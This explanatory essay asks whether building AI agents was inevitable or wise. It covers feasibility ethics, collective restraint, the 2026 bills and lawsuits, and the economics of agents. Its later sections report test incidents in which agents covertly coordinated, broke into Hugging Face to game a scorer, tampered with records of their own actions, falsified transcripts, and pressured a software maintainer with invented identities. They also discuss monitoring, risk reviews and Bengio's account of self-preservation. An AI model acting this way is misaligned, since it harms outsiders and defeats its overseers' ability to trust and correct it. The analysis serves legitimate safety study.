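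The political theorist David Wiens challenged Estlund's claim that people can do what they cannot bring themselves to do, and Estlund answered him in *Reply to Wiens* (2015). *The Relevance of Human Nature* (Southwood, 2015) describes the view that Estlund attacks as an apparent piece of common sense. Definitions of ability like Estlund's also face a well-known difficulty. A woman in a coma might manage to wave if she tried, but she can't try, so it is odd to say that she can wave. Estlund sets aside clinical cases such as phobias and compulsions. Even if Wiens is right, developers would have to show that they were unable to choose restraint, and the pauses of 2026 suggest that they can choose it at least briefly.

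### One developer and all of them together

A single developer could have declined to build agents but could not have stopped others from building them. All developers together could have prevented agents, at least in theory, by declining to build them. The inevitability argument is persuasive because no single developer could have prevented agents, but advice such as Drexler's was for the whole field.

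Under what Estlund calls the ability bridge principle, a society can meet a standard only if its members are able to do what that would take. Their ability isn't sufficient, though. Everybody in a burning theater can walk calmly to the exit, but if they can't reassure one another, they may still end up in a crush. Developers would likewise have needed some way to reach an agreement, check that others were keeping it and deal with newcomers.

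Preventing agents became harder over time. When Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke in 2011, few groups were trying to build AGI. By the spring of 2023, anyone with access to GPT-4 could write a loop like Auto-GPT's. Prevention would then have required the cooperation of thousands of hobbyists, or of OpenAI, which could have tried to block such programs. So a modest agreement may have been enough to prevent agents at one time, but not a few years later.

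The philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith distinguish hard constraints from soft ones. Hard constraints, such as the laws of physics, make an outcome impossible, while soft constraints, such as institutions and culture, make it less likely and can sometimes be changed. The obstacles to joint restraint in building AI agents were soft, so restraint was feasible to some degree, perhaps a low one.

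How inevitable agents are matters when deciding whether to campaign for restraint. In the earlier example, a tool was worth 4 points to everyone in total and an agent was worth −11, so getting developers to build the tool instead would gain 15 points. A campaign with a one-in-ten chance of success is worth 1.5 points, and it makes sense if it takes less than 1.5 points' worth of effort. With a one-in-a-thousand chance, it is worth 0.015 points and is probably a waste of effort. But building the agent is a mistake in both cases.

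### Professor Procrastinate

A campaigner still has to decide how far to adjust advice to what people will actually do. The standard case comes from *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter 1986). As Chung (2019) describes it in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate*, a professor is invited to review a book and is the best person for the job. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and the book would get no review, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, someone less suitable will review it.

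We can give these outcomes 10, 0 and 6 points. *Actualism* values each option by what would really happen if the person took it. Accepting is then worth 0 and declining 6, so the professor ought to decline. *Possibilism*, as Louise defines it, values each option by the best outcome it could lead to. Accepting could lead to 10, so he ought to accept.

Actualism seems to contradict itself here. Jackson and Pargetter hold that the professor ought to decline, and also that he ought to accept and write, since that is the best thing he can do. He can't do both, but they reply, in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that he can still do everything he ought to do. If he accepted and wrote, it would no longer be true that accepting leads to no review, so he would no longer have that reason to decline. Estlund adds, by comparison, that it is good to have steak and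 steak sauce, but it doesn't follow that it is good to have steak sauce.

Possibilists object that actualism lets people escape duties by being unreliable. The professor can write the review, so his laziness is a poor reason to excuse him from taking it on. Actualists can answer that if he accepts, as possibilists advise, and then doesn't write it, the book goes without a review. A compromise is to separate advice from duty, so that a friend might sensibly tell him to decline even if he has a duty to accept and write.

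Developers, like the professor, can have a problem with their own future conduct. Under Karnofsky's procedure, they would start with a program that only prints plans and automate more once it had earned their confidence. Suppose a company could follow this procedure but would automate without that confidence once its rivals caught up. An actualist would tell the company not to start if starting and then rushing is worse than staying out, while a possibilist would tell it to start and keep to the procedure. Someone deciding whether to found a safety-minded AI company faces much the same choice, and a good part of the disagreement about such companies is over what they will do under pressure later.

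A rival's conduct is different because a company does not control it. Possibilists and actualists can both treat it as part of the situation, and so accept advice such as "hold back if the others do, and otherwise build carefully".

Neither view supports the inevitability argument. Jackson and Pargetter think the professor ought to accept and write even though he certainly won't, and possibilists agree. Likewise, it could be true that developers ought to have held back together even if everyone knew they wouldn't.

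Estlund makes a related distinction between principles and proposals, which he repeats in *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020). Only a proposal has to work given how people will behave. "Countries should agree not to build agents, and keep to the agreement" might be a sound principle even if a treaty to that effect might be a terrible proposal because half the signatories would secretly break it.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

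An engineer deciding whether to work on agents may care more about what difference one person makes than about what everyone should do. The usual test, given in the forum post *What Does Make a Difference?*, is to compare what happens if you act with what happens if you don't. If someone else would do the same thing anyway, your action makes no difference. The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) observes in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* that anyone who judges actions wholly or mainly by their consequences will find this argument very hard to challenge.

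Whether the argument from inevitability works for agents depends partly on whether one developer replaces another. Suppose a careful company's agent has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a reckless rival's has a 15% chance. With the same points as before, the rival's agent is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 200, or −21.5, against −11 for the careful company's. If the careful company can take the rival's place, building the agent improves the expected outcome by 10.5 points, although a tool would have been better still. But AI companies mostly sell their agents side by side. If both companies release agents and the risks are independent, the careful company's release raises the chance of at least one disaster from 15% to 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5%.

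A developer can also change what others do. Glover calls such indirect effects "spirals", and *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of university notes on his essay, explains that they can make a difference even when an action seems to make none. Releasing an agent may persuade rivals to hurry or bring new investors into the field, while refusing to build one may encourage other engineers to refuse. These effects are hard to estimate, so a confident claim that a developer's choice made no difference deserves as much distrust as a confident claim that it prevented an outcome.

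Other replies don't depend on whether one developer makes a difference. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but together they have killed someone. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Likewise, if each of ten developers says that the other nine would have built agents anyway, that may be true without excusing what the ten do together.

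Building agents can also be unfair. If other companies are giving something up by holding back, a company that builds takes advantage of them, even if its own agent hurts nobody. This reply is weaker when hardly anyone is holding back. Glover also discusses what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist who wrote that lies may come into the world, but not through him. An engineer can refuse in that spirit to build agents, but a more reckless engineer may take the job.

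### Technologies that people held back from

A general form of the inevitability claim is that people always build a technology if they expect to gain from it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects possible counterexamples, in which somebody could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it, because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect them. The table lists some well-known cases of restraint, though not all meet that definition.

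| Technology | What happened | A difference from AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in fridges and spray cans | Governments agreed in 1987 to cut their use because they destroy the ozone layer | Industry could develop substitutes, and scientists can detect cheating in the atmosphere |
| Gene-edited babies | Scientists largely held back, and a Chinese court jailed He Jiankui after he announced edited twins in 2018 | There was little money to make, and no country fell behind by waiting |
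| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines | No such infections took place until 2021, when ordinary trials had already shown that vaccines worked | Regulators and ethics committees could block a trial |
| Biological weapons | States agreed to a ban in 1972, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program | The weapons were hard to use without endangering one's own side |

The gene-editing case is the strongest counterexample to the view that a single defector makes restraint hopeless. When He Jiankui broke ranks, other scientists condemned him instead of racing to catch up. But holding back a technology does not prove that holding back was wise, just as deploying one does not prove that deployment was. Infecting volunteers with covid in 2020 might have shown sooner which vaccines worked and saved many lives.

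Agents are probably harder to refrain from building than anything in the table. They make money immediately for both sellers and buyers, and governments want them for defense. A rule against them would also be hard to enforce, since a few lines of code can turn a tool into an agent. A ban on biological weapons without inspections did not stop a determined government, and checking what software a rival is running is not obviously easier than inspecting for such weapons.

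In other respects AI should be easier to restrain. Training the strongest models takes enormous data centers and scarce chips, which are much more visible than a microbiology laboratory. A developer who believes that AI could kill everyone also has a selfish reason to stop, unlike the people in AI Impacts' cases, who gave something up for others. These differences help with the most powerful future systems, but a hobbyist can build an agent without having a data center.

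These cases refute the claim that people *always* build what pays. They don't show that anyone could have stopped agents in particular.

### Forecasts that help themselves come true

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described how a false rumor that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A forecast that agents are inevitable can work the same way, but only if developers' choices depend on what they expect others to do. Such a forecast can change what developers choose in this third market, but not in Market 2, described earlier, where building is the better choice whatever the rival does.

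| Market 3 | Firm B builds | Firm B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A builds** | 2, 2 | 5, 0 |
| **Firm A holds back** | 0, 5 | 6, 6 |

Both firms do best if both hold back, perhaps because a disaster would ruin the winner too. If Firm A thinks Firm B will build with probability *q*, it expects 6(1 − *q*) from holding back and 2*q* + 5(1 − *q*) from building. Holding back is better as long as *q* is below one third. If each firm thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will build, both will hold back. If confident articles predicting that firms will build raise those estimates to 50%, both will build, as the articles predicted.

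Claims of inevitability can also influence people outside the firms. Investors put money into what they expect to happen, engineers train for it, and legislators may stop drafting laws they think are hopeless. Approval can shift too, as it did among the Stanford students who read forecasts about their fees. People who profit from building agents have an interest in calling it unstoppable.

It is hard to tell how much forecasts of agents helped to bring them about. The economic reasons Gwern gave would have existed if nobody had written about them, and some forecasts help prevent what they predict, as when a warning of disaster leads to a law that averts it. "Everyone knew it was coming" is a weaker defense when the people who say it helped to bring it about, but the forecast might have come true without their help.

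### Attempts to reopen the choice in 2026

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that treats the future of AI as a choice. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would prohibit any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors also want the United States to seek international agreements, which partly answers the objection that other countries would continue anyway.

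The bill bans AI systems based on their capability, whether they are tools or agents. A system that only answered questions could be banned if it were capable enough, while a modest agent that books restaurants would not be. The definition also covers systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the banned level of capability, which would matter for a tool that needs only a loop added to become an agent.

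Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass. Gioino's *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026) reported that it had not advanced since reaching the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. It would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto, and Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

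Voters have had more success with local restrictions. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reported that in the November midterms voters passed 46 of 47 measures limiting data center development. Those measures restrict buildings, not AI agents, and people voted for them for many reasons, but the results make it harder to claim that nobody can slow the industry down.

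On November 12, four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) quotes their complaint that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable". The suit relies on California's unfair competition law. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the practices the nonprofits call unlawful include deploying systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. Agents do these things, so the suit is closer than the bill to the old dispute over building agents. By mid-November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

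Florida had already asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was also pending in mid-November. Bot Mutiny mentions another lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Developers therefore face legal action both for continuing and for allegedly agreeing to slow down. If the law does forbid such agreements, the ban is one of the soft constraints on slowing down together, and Congress could remove it.

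### Once agents exist

None of these efforts can bring back the choice that developers had before they built the first agents, so nobody can now follow the advice never to build one. Now that agents exist, the options include restricting them, withdrawing some of them, making them safer and refusing to build more powerful ones. The best option may differ from what would have been best at the start. A hospital that has reorganized its work around an agent may do more harm by switching it off overnight than it would have done by never installing it.

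The question about leaded petrol changed in a similar way. In 1925 regulators had to decide whether to allow it. By the 1970s millions of American cars ran on it, and regulators had to decide how fast to remove the lead. Removing it in stages was reasonable with so many cars on the road, but that does not show that allowing it in 1925 was right.

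## What deployed agents have shown about benefits and risks

Whether it was wise to build agents depends partly on how they behave, and people have learned a good deal about that by running them. Supporters mostly expected agents to be very useful and reasonably easy to control, while many opponents expected capable agents to cheat or escape human control. These were technical predictions about what agents would do if people built them, and experience has strengthened some and weakened others.

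Much of the evidence came in 2026, too late to guide the people who built the first agents, but it helps somewhat in judging their decision to build them. If an argument that developers could have read in 2020 correctly predicted how agents would go wrong, it was probably a good argument at the time, though outcome bias makes it easy to give a correct prediction too much weight.

### Useful work and useful lessons

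The main argument for agents is that they do work people want done, including long programming jobs, and sell well against plain chatbots.

Running agents also teaches developers things they could not have worked out beforehand. OpenAI investigated after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to its report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were attempting a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI concluded that its agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible, and that some took increasing risks instead. It now rewards models in training for recognizing a broken task and stopping.

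This lesson probably could not have come from a tool, or from an agent too weak to get around its restrictions. But it came mainly from an unreleased model in an internal test. Like Amodei's argument for studying agents, it therefore does little to justify selling them.

### Christiano's case for language-model agents

Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), argued in 2023 that publishing what agents can and can't do reduces the risks from powerful AI, even if it also draws investment into agents. One reason he gave, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, was that agents built from language models are a comparatively safe route to powerful AI.

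The typical agent of 2023 was a program like Auto-GPT. It wrote out its plan and passed instructions between steps in English, so a person could read what it was doing. Christiano was more afraid of a single network that developers had trained by trial and error to get results, without anyone being able to follow how it got them. If capable AI was coming anyway, he preferred the kind that worked in readable steps. He also worried that if the underlying models kept improving while nobody worked on agents, somebody might later put a much stronger model in a loop and get a dangerous agent with little warning.

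The argument depended on agents continuing to work that way. Some of his readers doubted this because they expected developers to train agents by trial and error on long, complicated tasks, as developers later did. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, writes that companies now train agents "with RL [reinforcement learning] to get as much reward as they can". He says it had long seemed possible in theory that this would lead agents to undermine human control and hide that they had done so. He thinks recent incidents show that the danger is no longer just theoretical.

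The advantage he saw in readable steps partly remains. Today's agents still do much of their reasoning in words, in a "chain of thought" that developers can record. After the Hugging Face incident, two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI reading what the agents had written. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs the agents' motives in some detail from that text.

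But they also found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their chain of thought, which is fortunate, but later agents may differ.

### How much of the benefit needed an agent

Benefits that a tool could also have delivered are a weak argument for building agents. Mathematics is a rough test of this, because in 2026 AI produced important results both from single prompts and in teams of agents.

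In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. In December, Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of objects called class groups. Radar Digital reported that a team of AI agents produced the proof, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

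These were different problems, and nobody has published a trial of both methods on the same set, so the results can't show how much the team added. "Single prompt" also describes only how often a person steps in. The model may still work for hours on its own, with a good deal of trial and error. But it produced a manuscript for mathematicians to read, and it could do so without permission to change anything in the outside world, which is very close to what Karnofsky meant by a tool. Proofs are also unusually easy to check, which removes much of Yudkowsky's worry about advice that nobody can verify.

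Mathematics is probably the most favorable case for tools, because the user needs only the answer. In programming, an agent that can run its code and fix the errors saves a person many rounds of copying and pasting. For expense claims or restaurant bookings, a tool that only explains what to do leaves most of the chore to the user. The benefits that most need agency are therefore largely savings of time and effort. These savings are real, but they differ from the cures and discoveries that people often mention when they defend building agents.

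Safety work provides a similar example. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude, its AI model, had broken into other people's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search relied on an agent to find the relevant transcripts and missed some. The company later filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter picked out. No human staff could have read so many, but a tool that isn't an agent can read a transcript and report what is in it.

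### RAND's estimate of what agents are worth

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the research organization RAND, is the most detailed attempt to estimate the difference. It models two extreme futures up to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people do their jobs. In Agent World, AI can replace workers and researchers entirely, and can multiply.

The two worlds have different equations for output, *Y*:

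- Tool World: *Y* = *K*^*α* × (*A* × *L*)^(1 − *α*)
- Agent World: *Y* = *K*^*α* × (*A* × (*L* + *ωN*))^(1 − *α*)

Here *K* is physical capital, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of human workers and *α* is 0.35. *N* is the number of AI agents, each doing the work of *ω* people, where *ω* is between one and ten. In Tool World the workforce grows only as fast as the population, while in Agent World companies can enlarge it by buying computers. Agents also raise *A* by working as researchers, whereas tools can only increase each human researcher's output, by 10% to 90%.

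Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, drawing the uncertain quantities at random.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Average GDP in 2045, relative to no AI | 1 | 1.03 | 3.68 |
| Average GDP in 2045, relative to Tool World | – | 1 | 3.55 |

Growth is thus 3.8 percentage points a year higher with agents than with tools on average, and 2.6 points higher at the median. Sytsma variously describes Agent World's 2045 economy as three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times the size of Tool World's, all roundings of 3.55. The slightly larger figure of 3.68 is relative to an economy with no AI.

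A few runs with explosive growth pull the average far above the typical result. At the median growth rates, Agent World is only about 1.65 times as large as Tool World after twenty years. The result also depends heavily on how many agents a given amount of computing hardware can support. Sytsma calls that number highly speculative and draws it from a range that spans a factor of a thousand.

The 3.8 points also don't measure the value of agency alone, because the two worlds differ in how intelligent the AI is as well as in how freely it acts. Tool World has narrow, specialized systems, while Agent World has AGI. A general model that solves an open problem from one prompt and returns the proof doesn't fit well in either world. The 90% limit on how much a tool can help a researcher already looks low for mathematics. Sytsma finds the 3.8-point gap unsurprising because he defined Tool World as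 an economy held back by the size of its population.

Agent World also assumes that developers have solved alignment. The model therefore estimates what agents would be worth if nothing went badly wrong, but not how likely that is. Sytsma calculates that the benefits of Tool World he left out, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how much one dislikes risk, to make up for the lost growth. He considers this a fairly modest requirement. For example, if a catastrophe would cost a hundred years' GDP, making it about one to three percentage points less likely would be enough to justify choosing tools.

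Most of the growth comes from runs in which agents make up at least 90% of researchers, while runs in which they make up less than 25% show very little. Christiano thinks handing AI research over to AI could cause capabilities to run out of control. If the results and Christiano are both right, the largest gains and the largest risks come from the same policy, and a cautious society can't easily have the gains without the risks.

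### The incidents of 2026

On July 8, OpenAI began a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to communicate. In less than a week, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, breaking into dozens of servers and obtaining some private data.

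Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were mainly looking for a way to fool the automated scorer, rather than to steal answers. They wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had found their answers, and hoped Hugging Face's systems held clues to how it worked. According to OpenAI, none of this improved their scores.

The agents often recognized that the attack was wrong or outside their task. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop others. But more than 90% of those active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in quickly. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system until another posted "GO", which it treated as authorization.

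Later that month the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes the institute as saying that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that agents tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer.

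That behavior bears directly on Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no reason to trick anybody. These agents had a reason, because they were pursuing a goal in the world and a person was in the way.

Anthropic found four cases of its own in which Claude had gained access to real companies' systems. Its evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude may therefore have mistaken real targets for simulated ones. That explanation does not apply to the UK test, where the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

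All these incidents happened in tests, not in ordinary commercial use. Testers asked the agents to break into things, usually with some safeguards switched off to see what the models could do, so the 10 runs out of 122 can't be used to estimate how often a customer's agent will misbehave. They do show that, when the usual restraints were missing, some of the most capable models would harm outsiders to complete a narrow task without being told to.

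### How the developers replied

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and pointed out that the agents had lacked protections its customers' agents have. It repeated the test with the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT and found that they could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

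This is decent evidence that safeguards work on a kind of misbehavior people already know about. OpenAI's use of them is less reassuring, because the company had monitors of this kind in July but was not running them on these tests. One of its teams had noticed unauthorized messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what that activity meant.

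Anthropic likewise accepted that better security was only part of the solution. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also expect that tighter security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

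### Bengio's explanation

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, attributes the misbehavior to how developers train models.

Developers first train a model to imitate human writing. The people who wrote the text were pursuing goals, and self-preservation and control over one's circumstances are common themes in it, so the model picks up some of the same patterns. Developers then use trial and error to make the model better at reasoning, using software and pleasing human raters. After training, it keeps behaving as if it were still being rewarded. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so a system that is good at finding ways to reach its goals will tend to find these, even if nobody asked for them. Cooperating also helps agents whose goals overlap.

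Bengio offers these as hypotheses, and uses "seek" and "try" as shorthand for how such systems behave, without implying anything about consciousness. He thinks misbehavior could become more severe as models improve, because a larger model with more training searches better. He also thinks developers could avoid this by changing the principles on which they train the most advanced models.

OpenAI's findings fit Bengio's account. Elaborate cheating and unauthorized communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, and OpenAI says training then reinforced the cheating. But the findings also fit a more hopeful explanation, that the company rewarded the wrong behavior in some tasks and can correct it. Future models will help to separate the two explanations by showing whether the corrections keep working as models become more capable or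 whether worse forms of cheating replace the old ones, which would support Bengio's forecast. Christiano's view lies in between. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarizes him as expecting such fixes to help for the next few generations of models, but giving no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

One of Bengio's examples is flattery, which a chatbot can engage in without taking any action in the world. Models trained on human approval tend to flatter people because raters often prefer a pleasing answer to a true one, and Bengio notes that the consequences are sometimes tragic. This supports Drexler's and Yudkowsky's warnings about advice, and it counts against the idea that developers would have avoided these problems by staying with tools. Agents can still do harm that such a chatbot can't, such as breaking into a company's servers.

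### How much risk remains

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues that the company's own models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The argument rests on several claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior would very likely have been noticed. Anthropic also lists ways it could be mistaken, such as that models may recognize tests more often than it believes and that their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with size. It raised its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

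METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and covered only one document, and Anthropic had a veto over it but did not use it.

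Such reassurance doesn't last long, because developers are working hard to make models more capable. In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the risk that AI will speed up AI research, this time with extensive access to private data. The evaluators again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

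More testing may not settle the matter soon. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no established methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at the tests.

### Agreeing on the evidence and disagreeing about the verdict

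Two people who accept every finding above can still disagree about whether building agents is worthwhile, because the answer also depends on how much they think there is to gain and lose.

Let *G* be the gain if agents succeed, *L* the loss if they cause a catastrophe, and *p* the probability of catastrophe, with not building agents counted as zero. The expected value of building is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. This is positive only when

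*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the loss is nine times the gain, building is worthwhile as long as the probability of catastrophe is below 10%. If the loss is 99 times the gain, the probability has to be below 1%.

Christiano's own estimates illustrate how much this matters. In September 2026 he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures are only illustrative here because he presented them as rough expressions of his beliefs and they cover AI development as a whole.

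| Loss compared with gain | Break-even probability | Worthwhile at 4%? | Worthwhile at 15%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| 9 times | 10% | Yes | No |
| 99 times | 1% | No | No |

No experiment on agents can show which row is correct. Someone who counts only people alive today, many of whom will die of diseases that AI might help cure, could reasonably put the loss at a few times the gain. Someone who also counts everyone who would otherwise be born in future centuries may put it at thousands of times the gain, so the two could read the same METR review and reach opposite conclusions.

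People can also agree on how strong a piece of evidence is and still end up with different probabilities. Suppose two people think the Hugging Face incident was three times as likely if current methods are heading for catastrophe as if they are not. If the first person put the probability of catastrophe at 1% before the incident and the second put it at 20%, their updated probabilities are about 3% and 43%. If the loss from a catastrophe is nine times the gain from building agents without one, the first person still favors building them and the second still opposes it.

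### The world in which people built only tools

The formula treats the alternative to agents as free of risk. But tools could also lead to catastrophe, perhaps because somebody uses their advice to build a weapon, or because they mislead people in the way Yudkowsky described. If tools carry a probability *t* of the same catastrophe, agents are the better choice when

(1 − *p*)*G* > (*p* − *t*)*L*.

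Whether agents are worth building depends partly on how risky tools are. Suppose the loss from a catastrophe is 99 times the gain from agents, *G*, and agents have a 4% chance of causing one. If tools are perfectly safe, agents are clearly worse, because their expected gain is 0.96*G* and their expected loss is 3.96*G*. If tools carry a 3.5% risk, agents come out ahead, because they add only half a percentage point of risk, which raises the expected loss by about 0.5*G*.

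Nobody can measure *t*, because nobody can observe the world in which people built only tools. The gain from agents, meaning how much better off people are than they would have been in that world, is uncertain for the same reason. The chatbots of 2022 and 2023 are poor evidence of what that world would be like, because they were much weaker than today's models and developers soon put their effort into making models act.

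A company could run a smaller comparison by giving half its teams an agent and the other half the same model without permission to act, then counting the hours saved and the mistakes made. This would measure everyday benefits and harms well, but it would miss a disaster that is rare or that needs thousands of agents working together. Both groups would also still be using a model that developers had trained to be an agent. A fairer comparison would use a capable system designed from the start not to pursue goals, such as the Scientist AI proposed in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, though agents would have had several more years of development.

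## Scientist AI and whether it keeps the question open

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed Scientist AI as a safer alternative to agents. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop it.

Like Karnofsky's tool, Scientist AI would leave decisions to people, but its designers also want to remove the incentive that worried Yudkowsky, which was to give false advice whenever that scored well. Its central component would estimate what is true, and would not be scored on what happens when people hear its answers.

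### Statements in, probabilities out

That component is a neural network called the Predictor. It takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it assigns a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A language model instead calculates how likely each word is to come next. If most of its training text described the Earth as flat, it would learn to describe it that way too.

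LawZero's remedy is "contextualization". Before training, software labels direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and mathematical proofs as facts. It rewrites nearly everything else as a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. "The Earth is flat" becomes "a web page stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which can be true even though the Earth is round. The Predictor treats the claim itself as a hypothesis and estimates its probability from all the evidence. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that flooding the internet with such pages would mainly teach the Predictor about the people who write them.

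Contextualization is also supposed to make the system safer. Bengio blames some of the misbehavior of agents on the human goals they pick up by imitating text. For example, a model that learns to continue a liar's sentences learns to lie. LawZero hopes that a model can learn about lying without learning to lie if it instead learns "this man said he was at home, and he probably wasn't."

A second component, the Explainer, proposes hypotheses that might help answer a question. If someone asks whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the Explainer might suggest a sketch of a proof, and the Predictor would then estimate how likely each step is to be correct. The Explainer doesn't need to be trustworthy, because it only makes suggestions. People can also read the steps.

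Fornasiere and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree with three ingredients: intelligence, goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and "affordances", meaning the actions open to a system. Bathroom scales have few affordances because they can only display a weight, while a chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. LawZero wants a highly intelligent system with few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible, which is what "non-agentic" means here.

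### Training that ignores consequences

A system that only makes predictions could still have an incentive to influence the outcomes it predicts. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose in the World Cup, then plays for Brazil and throws the game. An AI rewarded whenever its forecasts came true would have a similar incentive.

The Predictor's training is therefore meant to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that nothing in it rewards or penalizes the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. The training data are fixed, and the score depends only on how closely the Predictor's probabilities match what those data support. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results, as well as the subtler practice of releasing several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts turn out best. Later events can go into the data for a future version,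 but only as further observations.

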